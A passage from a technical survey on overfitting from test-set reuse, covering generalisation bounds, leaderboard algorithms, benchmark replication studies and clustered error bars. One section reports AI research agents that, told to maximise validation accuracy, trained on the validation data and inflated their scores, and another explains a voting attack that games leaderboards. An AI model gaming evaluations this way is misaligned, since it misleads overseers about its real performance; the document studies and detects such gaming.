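Here $I$ is the mutual information between the data and the selection, which measures how much the choice depended on the data. It is at most the logarithm of the number of possible choices. If the person had to pick one of 20 batches of 100 X-rays drawn up beforehand, $I$ is at most $\ln 20$ and the bound is 12 points. If the person could pick any 100 of the 1,000, the bound exceeds 100 points and guarantees nothing. The sample size in the bound is the number of selected examples, so a larger store to choose from doesn't help.

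### Sequences chosen by an opponent

In the extreme case, an opponent studies the classifier and picks each X-ray to fool it. A classifier that never changes can then be wrong every time, whatever its held-out loss was.

Online learning gets a guarantee even here, by asking for less and letting the learner adapt. Suppose the learner has $N$ fixed rules, each with an initial weight of 1. In each round it picks a rule at random, with probability proportional to its weight, and uses that rule's prediction. It then sees the right answer and multiplies every rule's weight by $e^{-\eta \times \text{loss}}$, so that rules with high losses fade. With a suitable $\eta$, the learner's expected average loss over $T$ rounds satisfies

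$$\text{learner's average loss} \;\le\; \text{average loss of the best fixed rule} + \sqrt{\frac{\ln N}{2T}}.$$

The difference between the two losses, called the average regret, is at most 5.9 percentage points for 1,000 rules and 1,000 rounds. The opponent may know all the weights but must choose each case before the learner makes its random pick.

The proof follows the total weight, which starts at $N$. If $p_t$ is the learner's expected loss in round $t$, the total after that round is at most $e^{-\eta p_t + \eta^2/8}$ times what it was. (This uses the same fact about exponentials as Hoeffding's inequality, applied to the learner's random pick instead of to the data.) At the end, the total must still be at least the weight of the best rule, $e^{-\eta L^*}$, where $L^*$ is that rule's total loss. Comparing the two gives

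$$\sum_t p_t \le L^* + \frac{\ln N}{\eta} + \frac{\eta T}{8},$$

and $\eta = \sqrt{8\ln N/T}$ makes the right-hand side smallest.

The guarantee is relative to the best of the 1,000 rules, so if that rule errs on 40% of the sequence, the learner may err on 46%. The guarantee also requires someone to supply the right answer after every prediction. It applies only to a learner that keeps updating, so it doesn't cover a finished classifier installed in a hospital.

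An absolute guarantee is possible if some rule makes no errors. Hardt and Recht describe an early example for the perceptron, Frank Rosenblatt's image classifier of 1957, which adjusts its coefficients after each mistake. If some linear rule separates the two classes perfectly, with a gap between them, the perceptron makes only a limited number of mistakes, whatever order the images come in. This guarantee doesn't depend on how the data arise, but it does assume that such a rule exists for all future images.

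### The best of many candidates

Here the test examples are independent again, but the builders use them to choose among $k$ finished classifiers. They score every classifier on the same $n$ X-rays and install the one with the lowest held-out loss. Hoeffding's inequality for a single classifier doesn't cover the one they install, because it probably did better on these X-rays than it would on average.

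By Hoeffding's inequality, any particular candidate's held-out loss is too low by at least $\varepsilon$ with probability at most $e^{-2n\varepsilon^2}$. The probability that at least one of several events happens is at most the sum of their probabilities, which is called the union bound. So the probability that any candidate's score is too low by $\varepsilon$ is at most $k e^{-2n\varepsilon^2}$. Setting this equal to $\delta$ shows that, with probability at least $1-\delta$, every candidate satisfies

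$$L_P(f) < \hat L(f) + \sqrt{\frac{\ln(k/\delta)}{2n}}.$$

Since the bound holds for all the candidates at once, it holds for whichever one the builders pick. With 1,000 candidates and 1,000 examples, the margin at 95% confidence is 7.0 points, compared with 3.9 for a single candidate. A million candidates would raise it only to 9.2, because $k$ appears inside a logarithm.

The extra width reflects a real effect of choosing the best score. If 1,000 classifiers all have a true error rate of 5% and make unrelated mistakes, the best of them will have a test error of about 3%. Blum and Hardt (2015), in *The Ladder*, prove that no method can guarantee an error below the order of $\sqrt{\ln k/n}$ when estimating the best candidate's loss, even if the candidates were fixed in advance. In practice, candidates often make similar mistakes, which reduces the winner's advantage from luck. The simplest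 fix is to test the winner again on fresh examples, which brings the margin back to 3.9 points.

### Training as selection

Fitting a model is selection on a far larger scale. The training procedure picks one model out of all those it could have produced, and it uses the training loss to pick. If a file of $b$ bits is enough to specify the model, there were at most $2^b$ candidates, and the union bound gives a margin of

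$$\sqrt{\frac{b\ln 2 + \ln(1/\delta)}{2n}}$$

above the training loss. For a model with a million adjustable numbers of 32 bits each, the margin stays above 100 points until there are more than 11 million training examples.

Counting bits is wasteful when many models give the same answers on the data. The VC dimension $d$, which the domain-adaptation bounds also used, allows a count of distinct answers instead. A class with VC dimension $d$ can label $n$ inputs in at most $(en/d)^d$ ways (for $n \ge d$), which for large $n$ is far fewer than the $2^n$ conceivable ways. One standard version of the resulting bound has a margin of

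$$\sqrt{\frac{8}{n}\Big(d\ln\frac{2en}{d} + \ln\frac4\delta\Big)}.$$

For $d = 10$ and 10,000 training examples, the bound is 27 percentage points. It also holds for infinite classes with finite VC dimension.

PAC-Bayes bounds treat candidates unequally. Before seeing the data, the builders give each model $f$ a prior weight $p(f)$, with the weights adding up to 1, and the margin for $f$ then contains $\ln(1/p(f))$ in place of $\ln k$. If training ends at a model that the builders thought likely beforehand, they get a tight bound. The general version is for a model drawn at random from a distribution $\rho$, which may depend on the data. With a prior distribution $\pi$, the margin is

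$$\sqrt{\frac{\mathrm{KL}(\rho\,\|\,\pi) + \ln(2\sqrt n/\delta)}{2n}},$$

where $\mathrm{KL}(\rho\,\|\,\pi)$ measures how far training moved $\rho$ from the prior. The bounds for language models that grow with compressed size use the same idea, with more prior weight on models that have short descriptions.

All these bounds hold for every model in the class at once. They therefore hold even if the builders chose the model based on earlier results, as Dwork, Feldman and colleagues (2015) point out in *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse*. But the margin is useful only if the class is small enough, and a competition organiser can't restrict what people submit.

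### Reusing a test set in the light of earlier scores

The 7-point margin for 1,000 candidates holds only if nobody designed any of them after seeing a test score. Builders usually score a model and use the result to decide what to try next. The later models then depend on the test examples, so Hoeffding's inequality no longer applies to them.

Suppose 1,000 random guessers answer 1,000 yes-or-no test cases, and each guesser has decided its answer to every possible case by tossing a coin. All of them have an accuracy of 50% on new cases. On the test set, their numbers of right answers have a mean of 500 and a standard deviation of 15.8. If we then reverse all the answers of every guesser that scored below 50%, one with 480 right answers ends up with 520. The average distance from the mean is 0.8 standard deviations, so the guessers now average about 512.6 right answers.

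The final step is a majority vote among the 1,000 guesses on each case. On any one test case, the expected number of right votes is 512.6, again with a standard deviation of about 15.8. The majority is right if more than 500 votes are right, and 500 is 0.8 standard deviations below the expected number, so the majority is right about 79% of the time. On a new case, the guesses are coin tosses independent of the test set, and reversing a coin toss leaves it a coin toss, so the vote is right 50% of the time.

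The best single guesser would have scored about 55%, which is within the 7-point margin. The vote's score is 29 points too high because the vote was not one of the 1,000 original candidates, so the margin does not cover it. The vote depends on whether each of the 1,000 guessers scored above or below 50% on the test set, and each of the $2^{1000}$ possible sets of results leads to a different way of combining the guessers. A union bound over all these combinations is correct, but its margin of 59 points makes it nearly useless.

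Blum and Hardt describe a version of this attack that discards guessers that score below 50% instead of reversing them. It would give a score of about 71% here. They prove that with $k$ submissions the score can be too good by order $\sqrt{k/n}$, compared with $\sqrt{\ln k/n}$ for candidates that don't depend on earlier scores. The attack works even if the reported scores are off by as much as $1/\sqrt n$, or about 3 points in this example, so a little rounding doesn't prevent it.

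An analyst can get a misleading held-out score without trying to cheat. Dwork and colleagues simulated an analyst with 10,000 training examples, 10,000 held-out examples and 10,000 measurements per example, all pure noise. The analyst kept the measurements whose correlation with the label was large enough in both sets and had the same sign, then combined the 500 with the largest training correlations into a simple vote. This is a fairly ordinary way to build a classifier. Its accuracy on the held-out set was over 63%, but its true accuracy was 50%. Dwork and colleagues add that cross-validation, which rotates the roles of training and test data, would not have solved the problem.

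Only experiments can show how often real benchmarks suffer from this. The theory covers the worst case, where it limits what any repair can achieve. *Preserving Statistical Validity in Adaptive Data Analysis* (2014), an earlier paper by the same group, showed that a sample of size $n$ can support accurate answers to a number of adaptively chosen questions that grows exponentially with $n$, but the method takes too long to run. Other researchers proved that, under standard cryptographic assumptions, no efficient method can handle more than roughly $n^2$ questions from an opponent who knows the true distribution.

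### The reusable holdout

Dwork and colleagues get around this limit by releasing the held-out loss for only some of the models an analyst submits. Their algorithm, Thresholdout, controls access to the held-out set, while the analyst can use the training set freely. When the analyst submits a model, the algorithm compares its average loss on the two sets. If the losses differ by less than a threshold with random noise added, it returns the training loss. Otherwise, it returns the held-out loss with noise added and subtracts one from a budget. When the budget runs out, it stops answering.

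The noise makes the procedure differentially private, which means that replacing any one held-out example would barely change the probability of any answer. The analyst therefore can't learn much about particular examples or fit a model to their peculiarities. A series of private answers is still private, though less strongly, and nothing the analyst does with the answers can undo that. *Algorithmic Stability for Adaptive Data Analysis* (2015) proved stronger accuracy guarantees for private procedures and extended them to statistics other than averages.

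The theorem for Thresholdout holds for a number of queries exponential in $n$, provided that the number of queries that overfit the training set grows more slowly than $n^2$. In the simulation with pure noise, Thresholdout kept the reported accuracy close to 50%.

The constants in the theorem are very large, however. For 1,000 queries with a budget of 10, guaranteeing accuracy to within 5 points with 95% confidence would take about 69 million held-out examples. Dwork and colleagues used less noise in their simulation than the proof requires, and they say the values in the proof are not meant for direct use. The simulation is therefore evidence that the method works in that case, but the theorem doesn't guarantee its result.

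### The Ladder and counting what leaks

Blum and Hardt's Ladder algorithm is designed for competitions, where a leaderboard only has to show the best score so far. When a submission beats the current best by more than a fixed step $\eta$, the Ladder publishes the submission's loss, rounded to a multiple of $\eta$. Otherwise it repeats the old best score, so the participant learns only that the submission didn't beat that score by more than $\eta$.

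Under the Ladder, only about 7 of 1,000 random guessers would set a new record, even without the minimum step, because each record makes the next one harder. A vote among those 7 gains almost nothing. For arbitrary submissions, Blum and Hardt prove that the error of the published best score is at most of order $(\ln(kn)/n)^{1/3}$. This bound is weaker than the $\sqrt{\ln k/n}$ bound for candidates fixed in advance, and they leave open whether the gap can be closed. When they replayed 1,785 submissions to a photo-rating contest on Kaggle, a machine-learning competition site, the Ladder produced almost the same ranking as the ordinary leaderboard.

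The proof works by counting the possible histories of feedback a participant could receive. A loss between 0 and 1 can fall by $\eta$ at most about $1/\eta$ times, so a history of the leaderboard consists of a few dates and a few rounded scores. Given any one history, the participant's next model is fixed without further reference to the test set, so Hoeffding's inequality applies to it. A union bound over all possible histories then covers every model the participant could submit.

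Bertran, Roth and Wu (2026), in *What Fits (Into Few Tokens) Doesn't Overfit*, state the general principle as a description-length bound. If a model depends on the test set only through a message from a set $\mathcal M$ that someone fixed beforehand, then with probability at least $1-\delta$ its held-out loss is within

$$\sqrt{\frac{\ln(2|\mathcal M|/\delta)}{2n}}$$

of its expected loss. They apply this to AI agents that do machine-learning research by repeatedly training models and checking them on a validation set. In their one-bit version of the Ladder, the agent learns only whether each model beat the previous best.

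Suppose the agent may make 50 queries and must stop after 7 improvements. The first model always counts as an improvement, so there is only one possible history at that point. By the seventh improvement, the six others can have fallen anywhere among the remaining 49 queries, which gives $\binom{49}{6}$, or about 14 million, histories. Dividing a 5% risk equally among the seven improvements, the margin for the $j$-th is

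$$\sqrt{\frac{1}{2n}\ln\frac{2\binom{49}{j-1}}{0.05/7}}.$$

With 5,000 validation examples, the margin grows from 2.4 points for the first improvement to 4.7 for the seventh. For comparison, 50 candidates fixed in advance would need a two-sided margin of 2.8 points. Adapting therefore widens the margin only modestly here, and it remains narrow enough to be useful. For error rates, Bertran and colleagues use a Chernoff bound to make the margin up to about twice as tight.

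Bertran and colleagues also apply the theorem to a short prompt that an agent writes after finishing its search. The prompt describes the agent's strategy, and a fresh agent that has never had access to the validation set uses it to train a model. With 32 tokens, a vocabulary of 100,000 and 5,000 examples, the margin is about 20 points, which they acknowledge is loose. The guarantee also covers only the second agent's model, not the original one.

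Both calculations assume that nothing about the validation set reaches the agent by another route. If the language model behind the agent was trained on some of those examples, the count of messages is wrong and the bound doesn't hold. Bertran and colleagues give reasons to think this did not happen in their experiments, but they accept that only data collected after the language model's training would rule it out.

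### Several candidates a round

*Which Self-Improvements Should We Trust?* (Sun, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) extends the counting to systems that improve themselves. In each round, such a system proposes $K$ changes to itself and adopts one if it scores better on a fixed test set. The paper's method, REUSE, tells the system only which change it adopted, if any. If the system has adopted $p$ changes before round $t$, there are $\binom{t-1}{p}K^p$ possible histories. REUSE divides the permitted risk of error among all the comparisons that could arise, so that with 95% confidence every adopted change is a real improvement.

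The required evidence grows as the search goes on. Suppose each round has 8 proposals, the test set has 2,000 cases, and the old and new versions get different results on 10% of them. By the approximate formula of Sun and colleagues, an improvement must be about 2.7 points to be detected reliably in the first round, and about 6 points in round 100 after three adopted changes.

They tested REUSE on forest-cover classification in 30 runs of 200 rounds each. With 2,000 test cases, always adopting the best-scoring change led to 75 mistaken adoptions, nearly a fifth of the total, in which the change brought no improvement on separate data. REUSE made no such mistakes. Yet the final systems were about equally good, so the mistaken adoptions did little lasting harm. A simpler rule, which splits the risk evenly over all 1,600 comparisons and makes no allowance for adaptivity, also made no mistaken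 adoptions, though it missed many good changes. The experiment therefore doesn't show that REUSE's allowance for adaptivity prevented the mistakes.

### Leaderboards with more than one score

The Ladder works because new records on a single score are rare. But many benchmarks report several scores, and different users care about different ones. In *How Reusable Are Benchmarks with Richer Feedback?*, Allouah and Duchi (2026) study leaderboards that must show the best model for any weighting of the scores a user chooses.

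Suppose one classifier has an error rate of 10% on adults and 90% on children, a second has 40% on both, and a third has 90% on adults and 10% on children. A hospital for adults would choose the first, a children's hospital would choose the third, and a hospital that treats both equally would choose the second. Each classifier is the best for one of these hospitals, so each sets a record and causes the leaderboard to release information. The possible number of such records grows exponentially with the number of criteria.

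For a fixed number of criteria, Allouah and Duchi prove that the test-set size needed for a given accuracy grows like $\ln k$ with the number of submissions $k$, just as it does for candidates fixed in advance. Their method, the Frontier Ladder, achieves this by releasing a noisy set of scores only when a submission is clearly the best under some weighting of the criteria. But once the number of criteria reaches a constant multiple of $\ln k$, the required size grows like $\sqrt k$, and tracking only the best model no longer gives an advantage. This is true even if the leaderboard gives only the winner's name. If users may compare models on only one criterion at a time, the number of criteria must be of order $k$ before the required size grows like $\sqrt k$.

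Allouah and Duchi also attacked saved results from four language-model benchmarks, each with five to ten criteria. They made thousands of routers, which randomly send each question to one of two language models, and combined the promising ones by majority vote into a final router. In one condition, the leaderboard revealed a router's score on every criterion unless an earlier submission was at least as good on all of them and better on one. On average across the benchmarks, the final router ranked first on the reused questions but not on held-out questions in 95% of trials. When the leaderboard revealed only new records on a single overall score, this happened in 49% of trials.

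These were deliberate attacks, with 2,048 submissions on one benchmark and 32,768 on each of the others. Allouah and Duchi leave open how often ordinary development runs into the problem. Requiring a minimum improvement reduced the number of false winners but did not make the two kinds of feedback equally safe. With a minimum of half a percentage point on one of the benchmarks, the router was a false winner in 67% of trials with task-by-task scores and 8% with a single score. Larger minimums also began to hide real improvements.

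## Experiments on reused and rebuilt test sets

In theory, someone who submits 1,000 random guessers to a leaderboard with 1,000 yes-or-no cases can combine them into a classifier that scores 79% there but does no better than chance on new cases. Researchers have reused the best-known image benchmarks for years, and each new model builds on earlier ones that scored well. If these models were as overfitted as the theory permits, their published accuracies would be a very poor guide to their performance on new images. Researchers can check for this by testing the same models on new examples.

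### New test sets for two old benchmarks

CIFAR-10 is a set of small photographs in ten classes, and ImageNet is a much larger set with 1,000 classes. By 2019, researchers had competed on both for almost a decade, often tuning their models directly on the test images. In *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?* (2019), Recht, Roelofs and colleagues built a second test set for each by repeating the original procedure as closely as they could. They took 2,000 images for CIFAR-10 from the larger collection used to create the original, and 10,000 for ImageNet from Flickr photos uploaded at about the same time as the originals. Two of the researchers labelled the CIFAR-10 candidates, and paid online workers judged the ImageNet candidates using instructions based on the original wording.

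Every model did worse on the new images. Accuracy fell by 3 to 15 percentage points on CIFAR-10 and by 11 to 14 on ImageNet, where the best model went from 83% to 72%. Chance can't explain falls of this size, since the 95% margin for 10,000 images is at most one point. Two possible causes remain: reuse may have inflated the old scores, and the new images may follow a slightly different distribution because people collected and labelled them differently. The drop in a single model's accuracy shows only their combined effect.

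Recht and colleagues separated the two by comparing many models. They found that later models led earlier ones by more on the new images than on the old. Overfitting should have shrunk that lead, because later models had usually gone through more rounds of tuning on the same test set and so should have had a larger false advantage on it. On CIFAR-10, the best model led an older method called random features by 12.8 points on the old images and 22.4 on the new ones. Across all the models, the order hardly changed, and each extra point of accuracy on the old test set went with about 1.7 extra points on the new one for CIFAR-10 and 1.1 for ImageNet.

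A simple model shows how harder images could produce this pattern. Suppose each image has a difficulty $\tau$, and a model with skill $s$ classifies it correctly with probability $\Phi(s - \tau)$, where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. If difficulty is normally distributed with mean $\mu$ and variance $\sigma^2$, the model's accuracy is

$$\Phi\!\left(\frac{s-\mu}{\sqrt{\sigma^2+1}}\right).$$

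Making all the images harder by the same amount then lowers $\Phi^{-1}(\text{accuracy})$ equally for every model. Recht and colleagues offer this only as an illustration, but it fits their numbers well. $\Phi^{-1}(\text{accuracy})$ falls by between 0.42 and 0.47 for the seven CIFAR-10 models in their main results, and by between 0.31 and 0.36 for the eight ImageNet models. A fall of 0.45 lowers an accuracy of 98.4% to 95.5%, and one of 85.6% to 73%. The better CIFAR-10 models lose fewer points because fewer images are near the limit of their ability, so they needn't be more robust in any deeper sense.

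Small choices in data collection can matter this much. Recht and colleagues recorded how many workers accepted each candidate ImageNet image as an example of its class, then made three test sets from the same pool of candidates and checked the labels in all three. Average accuracy was 2.1 points higher than on the original test set for the images that workers accepted most often, 3.2 points lower for a random sample of those that at least 70% of workers accepted, and 11.8 points lower for a set designed to match the acceptance rates of the original images.

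The last result is puzzling, because matching the acceptance rates should have made the new images about as hard as the old ones. One possible reason is that only about ten workers judged each image, so some of the many Flickr candidates that were poor examples of their class probably got good scores by luck. The matched set may therefore have contained harder images than the original, even though the measured acceptance rates were similar. Recht and colleagues conjecture that small differences in the human labelling caused the drop, but they did not identify which ones.

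Their design also can't detect overfitting if any amount of tuning on a test set inflates accuracy by about the same amount, because all the models would then drop together and keep their order. The theorems don't exclude this. By the description-length bound, accuracy on the 50,000 ImageNet images used for testing can be 11 points too high only if the model depends on those images through roughly 1,700 bits of information, and the exact scores of about 110 earlier models could supply that many.

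### Competitions with a second, hidden test set

Detecting a constant false gain requires new examples from exactly the same distribution as the old ones. Recht and colleagues knew of no such set for CIFAR-10 or ImageNet, but Kaggle creates one for each competition. It splits the test data into a public part, used for the scores that competitors see while they work, and a private part, used for the final ranking. In the photo-rating contest that Blum and Hardt studied, 3,600 test images were public and 8,400 were private. If the split is random, both parts follow the same distribution, and any systematic difference between the two scores comes from reuse of the public part.

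*A Meta-Analysis of Overfitting in Machine Learning* (Roelofs, Shankar and colleagues, 2019) compared public and final rankings in more than 100 Kaggle competitions held over several years, and found little evidence of substantial overfitting across many kinds of data, models and loss functions. *AI Competitions Provide the Gold Standard for Empirical Rigor in GenAI Evaluation* calls the result deeply surprising, given that thousands of teams may enter one competition. In the photo contest, Blum and Hardt found that the 50 best submissions tended to have slightly higher losses on the public images than on the private ones, probably because more of the hard images were in the public part.

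Some competitions are exceptions. *Kaggle Chronicles* (2025) plots those with the largest average differences between public and private scores and treats them as clear cases of overfitting. But a list of the largest differences doesn't show how common large differences are, and an easier public set would produce a difference without any overfitting. Unlike researchers who will report their score on a reused test set, Kaggle competitors have a reason not to optimize for the public score, since they know that only the private score will count in the end.

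Very small test sets are probably more vulnerable. According to *Revisiting the Task of Building Damage Assessment by Satellite Imaging* (2026), the organisers of the ARC Prize, a contest in solving abstract puzzles, had reported about 10,000 scores on the same 100 private tasks by 2024 and acknowledged a risk of overfitting. Even for 10,000 models fixed in advance, the margin of error on 100 independent tasks is 25 percentage points. The ImageNet results come from a test set of 50,000 images, so they are weak evidence about a test with 100 tasks.

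### Models that make the same mistakes

Reuse may have done so little damage partly because the models resemble one another. Mania, Miller and colleagues (2019), in *Model Similarity Mitigates Test Set Overuse*, compared 66 ImageNet models and counted how often two of them were both right or both wrong about an image. Pairs matched in this way on 85% of images on average, whereas models with the same accuracies but independent mistakes would have matched on 62%. All 66 models were right about 27.8% of the images and wrong about 4.7%.

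Chance produces smaller score differences between models that make similar predictions. Two models' scores can differ only because of images that exactly one of them gets right. If the models have the same true accuracy and such images make up 15% of a 50,000-image test set, chance differences between their scores have a standard deviation of 0.17 points, compared with 0.28 points if they make up 38%. Similarity also weakens the voting attack, which relies on many guessers with unrelated mistakes, because a vote among nearly identical models gives nearly the same predictions as each model alone.

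Mania and colleagues used this to sharpen the union bound. They calculated that, without using similarity, 50,000 images are enough to estimate the accuracy of about 257,000 models to within one percentage point, with 95% confidence that all the estimates hold at once. At the similarity found on ImageNet, the same number of images is enough for about four times as many models. The number of models rises to 100 million if every image is also assumed to be either easy for all models or one on which they err independently, but the ImageNet models only roughly satisfy this assumption.

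The fourfold increase narrows the margin for a given number of models by only about 4%, because the number of models appears inside a logarithm. All these counts also apply only to models fixed in advance. Mania and colleagues prove a better bound for adaptive searches, but it requires a small set of models to resemble every model the search could reach, and they did not verify this for a real search. They found that similarity persists when a program designs networks using earlier scores. Twenty networks from such a search on CIFAR-10 matched on 97.5% of images, compared with about 94% if their mistakes had been unrelated at the same accuracy. Similarity is probably one of several causes. Recht and colleagues suggest another, that researchers behave rather like Blum and Hardt's Ladder, building on a result only when it beats the previous best.

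### Tuning on the test set on purpose

These studies infer the effect of reuse from other people's past work, whereas *On Hyperparameter Tuning on the Test Set* (Fregonara, Viering and van Gemert, 2026) produced the effect deliberately. Hyperparameters are settings that builders choose before training, such as how fast the model learns. Textbooks recommend choosing them on a separate validation set, but the paper lists well-known models, including the language models BERT and RoBERTa, whose builders reported results on the same examples they had used for selection.

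Each run of the experiment used a new random split into training, validation and test data, and trained 30 models, each with a random hyperparameter configuration. The gap is the best test accuracy among the 30 minus the test accuracy of the model with the best validation accuracy. There were 30 runs for each of eight model architectures on each of five benchmarks, for a total of 36,000 trained models. The benchmarks were CIFAR-10, a set of artificial signals called MNIST-1D, and three language tasks, including MRPC, in which models classify whether two sentences mean the same thing.

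| Benchmark | Average gap, by architecture (points) | Run-to-run standard deviation (points) | Runs with no gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST-1D | 0.72–1.56 | 1.76–2.54 | 41.2% |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.08–0.18 | 0.21–0.29 | 48.3% |
| MRPC | 0.99–1.58 | 1.21–1.41 | 12.9% |

When there was no gap, it was nearly always because both rules had picked the same configuration. This was true of 98% of such runs on MNIST-1D and CIFAR-10 and 90% on MRPC. A larger search made little difference. With 100 configurations and 10,000 test examples, one MNIST-1D network had no gap in 16 of 30 runs, compared with 17 of 30 in the smaller search.

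Fregonara and colleagues report a statistically significant effect for all 40 combinations of architecture and benchmark, but their definition of the effect almost guarantees this. The configuration with the best test accuracy can't do worse on the test set than any other, so the gap is never negative. A few runs in which the two selection rules yield different configurations are enough for significance.

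In 20 of the 24 combinations in the table, the average gap was smaller than the standard deviation between runs with different data splits and random starting points. This comparison slightly understates the effect of tuning on the test set, because noise raises a score as often as it lowers it, while tuning on the test set can only raise it. On MNIST-1D, the second-best network scored 64.96% when tuned on the test set, enough to beat the 64.59% that the best network scored when tuned on validation data.

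Tuning all eight architectures on the test set left their order unchanged on MNIST-1D and CIFAR-10, and on MRPC only two neighbours swapped places. Fregonara and colleagues conclude that researchers should feel free to tune on the test set as long as they report it. That seems reasonable for comparing architectures, but a hospital that needs to know a model's error rate would still get an estimate that is too low.

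Fregonara and colleagues also tested the selected CIFAR-10 models on the 2,000 new images from Recht and colleagues. The models picked by the two rules did about equally well there, so tuning on the test set had raised the score without producing a better model. The false gain from one search of this size, 0.08 to 0.18 points, is too small to explain the 3 to 15 points lost on those images, though Fregonara and colleagues acknowledge that many research groups reusing the same test set could accumulate a larger gain. The random search also never used one score to choose the next configuration, so it tested the effect of picking the best of 30 fixed candidates rather than the adaptive reuse that worries theorists most.

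### Research agents that pass on a short prompt

The agents studied by Bertran and colleagues did adapt. Each agent, called an "explorer", was a Claude Opus model that edited a training script, trained a model and received its validation score, for up to several hundred rounds. The eight tasks ranged from predicting incomes to classifying images and training a small language model. The explorer never had access to the validation examples. Its neutral instructions told it to try a range of approaches and choose among them by the metric. The experimenters measured overfitting on a third set of examples that no agent used.

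They found almost none. On all eight tasks, whenever an explorer reached a new best validation score, its score on the third set was nearly as high.

Bertran and colleagues think the reason is that good strategies are short. A researcher may read hundreds of scores, but the final strategy is often a familiar type of network with a few well-chosen settings, and a short description can't contain much information about particular validation examples. To test this, they had a second agent compress the explorer's strategy into a prompt of at most 32 tokens. A third agent, the "reproducer", got only this prompt, the training data and some basic code, and trained a model from scratch.

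For 38 of the 41 best-so-far models, the reproducer's validation score was no more than 5% worse than the explorer's, in relative terms. The three failures were on ImageNet and CIFAR-10, where the prompt left out too much detail. Reproducers with an empty prompt did only about as well as the explorer's first attempt, so the prompts were passing on something the explorer had learned. In one language-modelling task, the strategy still worked when compressed to 16 tokens but not to 8.

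The explorers also made little use of the exact scores. In a second experiment, they learned only whether each model beat the previous best, and their final models were as good or slightly better on all eight tasks. On the five classification tasks, validation accuracy differed from accuracy on the third set by at most 1.9 points, within the theorem's limits for one-bit feedback.

### Agents told to maximise the score

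Bertran and colleagues then tried to make the agents overfit. They told the explorers that their only objective was to maximise validation accuracy and gave them the validation examples with the right answers. On five tasks they also shrank the validation set, for example from 5,000 images to 200 on CIFAR-10. On two of these five, they added wrong labels, which reward memorisation.

The agents soon began to train on the validation data. Some fine-tuned a finished model on it, and others mixed it into the training set. For 38 of the 102 best-so-far models, the validation score was more than 10% better than the score on the third set. In a typical run, the two scores rose together until the agent started to exploit the validation examples. After that, the validation score kept rising while the score on the third set stalled or fell.

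If such a gain comes from the validation examples, a reproducer without access to them should not achieve it. With prompts of up to 128 tokens, the reproducers fell more than 5% short of the explorer for all 38 overfitted models and for 6 of the other 64. Compression therefore detected overfitting with a sensitivity of 100% and a specificity of 91%.

These cases were easy to detect, however, because the agents had trained on the validation data and the reproducer did not have it. The thresholds were also coarse enough that a model with a validation accuracy of 90% and a true accuracy of 85% would have counted as honest, even though most benchmark disputes are about smaller gaps. Finally, the 102 models are correlated, since successive models from one search are often versions of the same strategy, so the perfect sensitivity rests on much less evidence than 38 independent cases would provide.

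### Self-improving systems on a reused benchmark

In the forest-cover experiment by Sun and colleagues, a language model proposed up to 1,600 changes to a classifier in each run. The experiment compared rules for adopting these changes, several of them taken from existing self-improving systems. With 2,000 evaluation examples, the worst of these rules led to 89 mistaken adoptions in 30 runs, or 20.7% of the total.

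Reusing the examples inflated the measured total improvement only slightly, by at most 0.47 points on average. The real improvement was between 6 and 7 points under most of the rules. For 1,600 models fixed in advance, the union bound would allow a single score to be off by up to 5.1 points.

With 10,000 evaluation examples instead of 2,000, the rule that had made 89 mistaken adoptions made 59. When the system always adopted the best-scoring change, mistaken adoptions only fell from 75 to 71, but the overstatement shrank from 0.43 points to 0.15. Any positive difference is enough for adoption under this rule, but with more examples the differences due to luck are smaller, so each mistake matters less.

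### Why the worst case is rare, and when it might not be

The experiments measure how much particular searches overfit the test set, which can be less than the limit the theorems set for any search. The voting attack is so effective because the attacker uses every chance difference between guessers and adds up a thousand of them. Ordinary researchers discard most of this information because they want to know whether a change helped. They try changes that have helped elsewhere and drop the ones that make no visible difference. The agents with one-bit feedback also went without most of this information, and they did no worse.

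This describes how people and agents usually search, and it could change with their instructions. Bertran and colleagues did not test an important case, an aggressive agent that receives only scores. Their neutral agents received only scores, while their aggressive agents also had the validation examples. Withholding the examples might not stop such an agent. The voting attack requires only scores, and Allouah and Duchi's routers reached first place on reused questions without being the best on new ones. An agent that can write the code to train an image classifier could presumably write the few lines needed to combine classifiers by vote.

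The results on CIFAR-10, ImageNet and Kaggle are decent evidence that people trying to build better models can reuse a large test set without much harm. They are weaker evidence about an agent told to raise the score by any means. A developer who uses such an agent can limit the feedback to one bit per model, or score the final model on examples that played no part in the search. Examples drawn after the search ends meet this condition, because the agent can't have fitted its model to them.

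## Experiments on correlated test examples

People who report error bars for a language model's benchmark score usually treat the questions as independent. They estimate the standard error, which is the standard deviation of the score over repeated draws of the questions, and give a 95% interval that extends 1.96 standard errors either side of the score. If many questions share a passage or a template, this interval is too narrow. Researchers have measured the problem by recalculating standard errors on real scores, and by drawing many tests from a pool with a known average score and counting how often the interval contains that average.

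### Clustered standard errors on real benchmarks

Miller's clustered standard error for $n$ questions is

$$\mathrm{SE}_{\text{clustered}} = \sqrt{\mathrm{SE}^2 + \frac{1}{n^2}\sum_c\sum_i\sum_{j\ne i}(s_{i,c}-\bar s)(s_{j,c}-\bar s)}.$$

Here $\mathrm{SE}$ is the ordinary standard error, $s_{i,c}$ is the score on question $i$ of cluster $c$, and $\bar s$ is the average score. The sums run over every pair of different questions in the same cluster. Each product is positive if the model scored above $\bar s$ on both questions or below it on both, and negative otherwise. If the questions in a cluster are unrelated, the products roughly cancel, and the clustered standard error is close to the ordinary one. If a model gets either all or none of the 20 questions about each passage right, every product is positive, and the clustered standard error is $\sqrt{20}$, or about 4.5, times the ordinary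 one.

Miller calculated both for Anthropic models on two reading tests, DROP and RACE-H, and on MGSM, which has 250 school maths problems, each in ten languages. The last column below shows the effective sample size, which is the number of questions divided by the square of the ratio.

| Benchmark | Questions | Clusters | Ordinary SE (points) | Clustered SE (points) | Ratio | Effective sample size |
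|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DROP | 9,622 | 588 | 0.44 | 1.34 | 3.05 | about 1,030 |
| RACE-H | 3,498 | 1,045 | 0.46 | 0.51 | 1.10 | about 2,900 |
| MGSM | 2,500 | 250 | 0.86 | 1.62 | 1.88 | about 710 |

DROP has nearly three times as many questions as RACE-H but provides much less information. It has about 16 questions per passage, compared with three or four in RACE-H, and the answers within a passage are more alike. If each benchmark's clusters were equal in size, these ratios would imply a within-cluster correlation of about 0.5 for DROP, 0.3 for MGSM and 0.1 for RACE-H.

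Repeated answers to one question also form a cluster, so Miller warns against pooling them as if they were independent. In his example, the model's chance of getting a question right is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1, so two answers to the same question have a correlation of 1/3. Ten answers then give only as much precision as 2.5 independent ones, and no number of repeats gives more precision than three.

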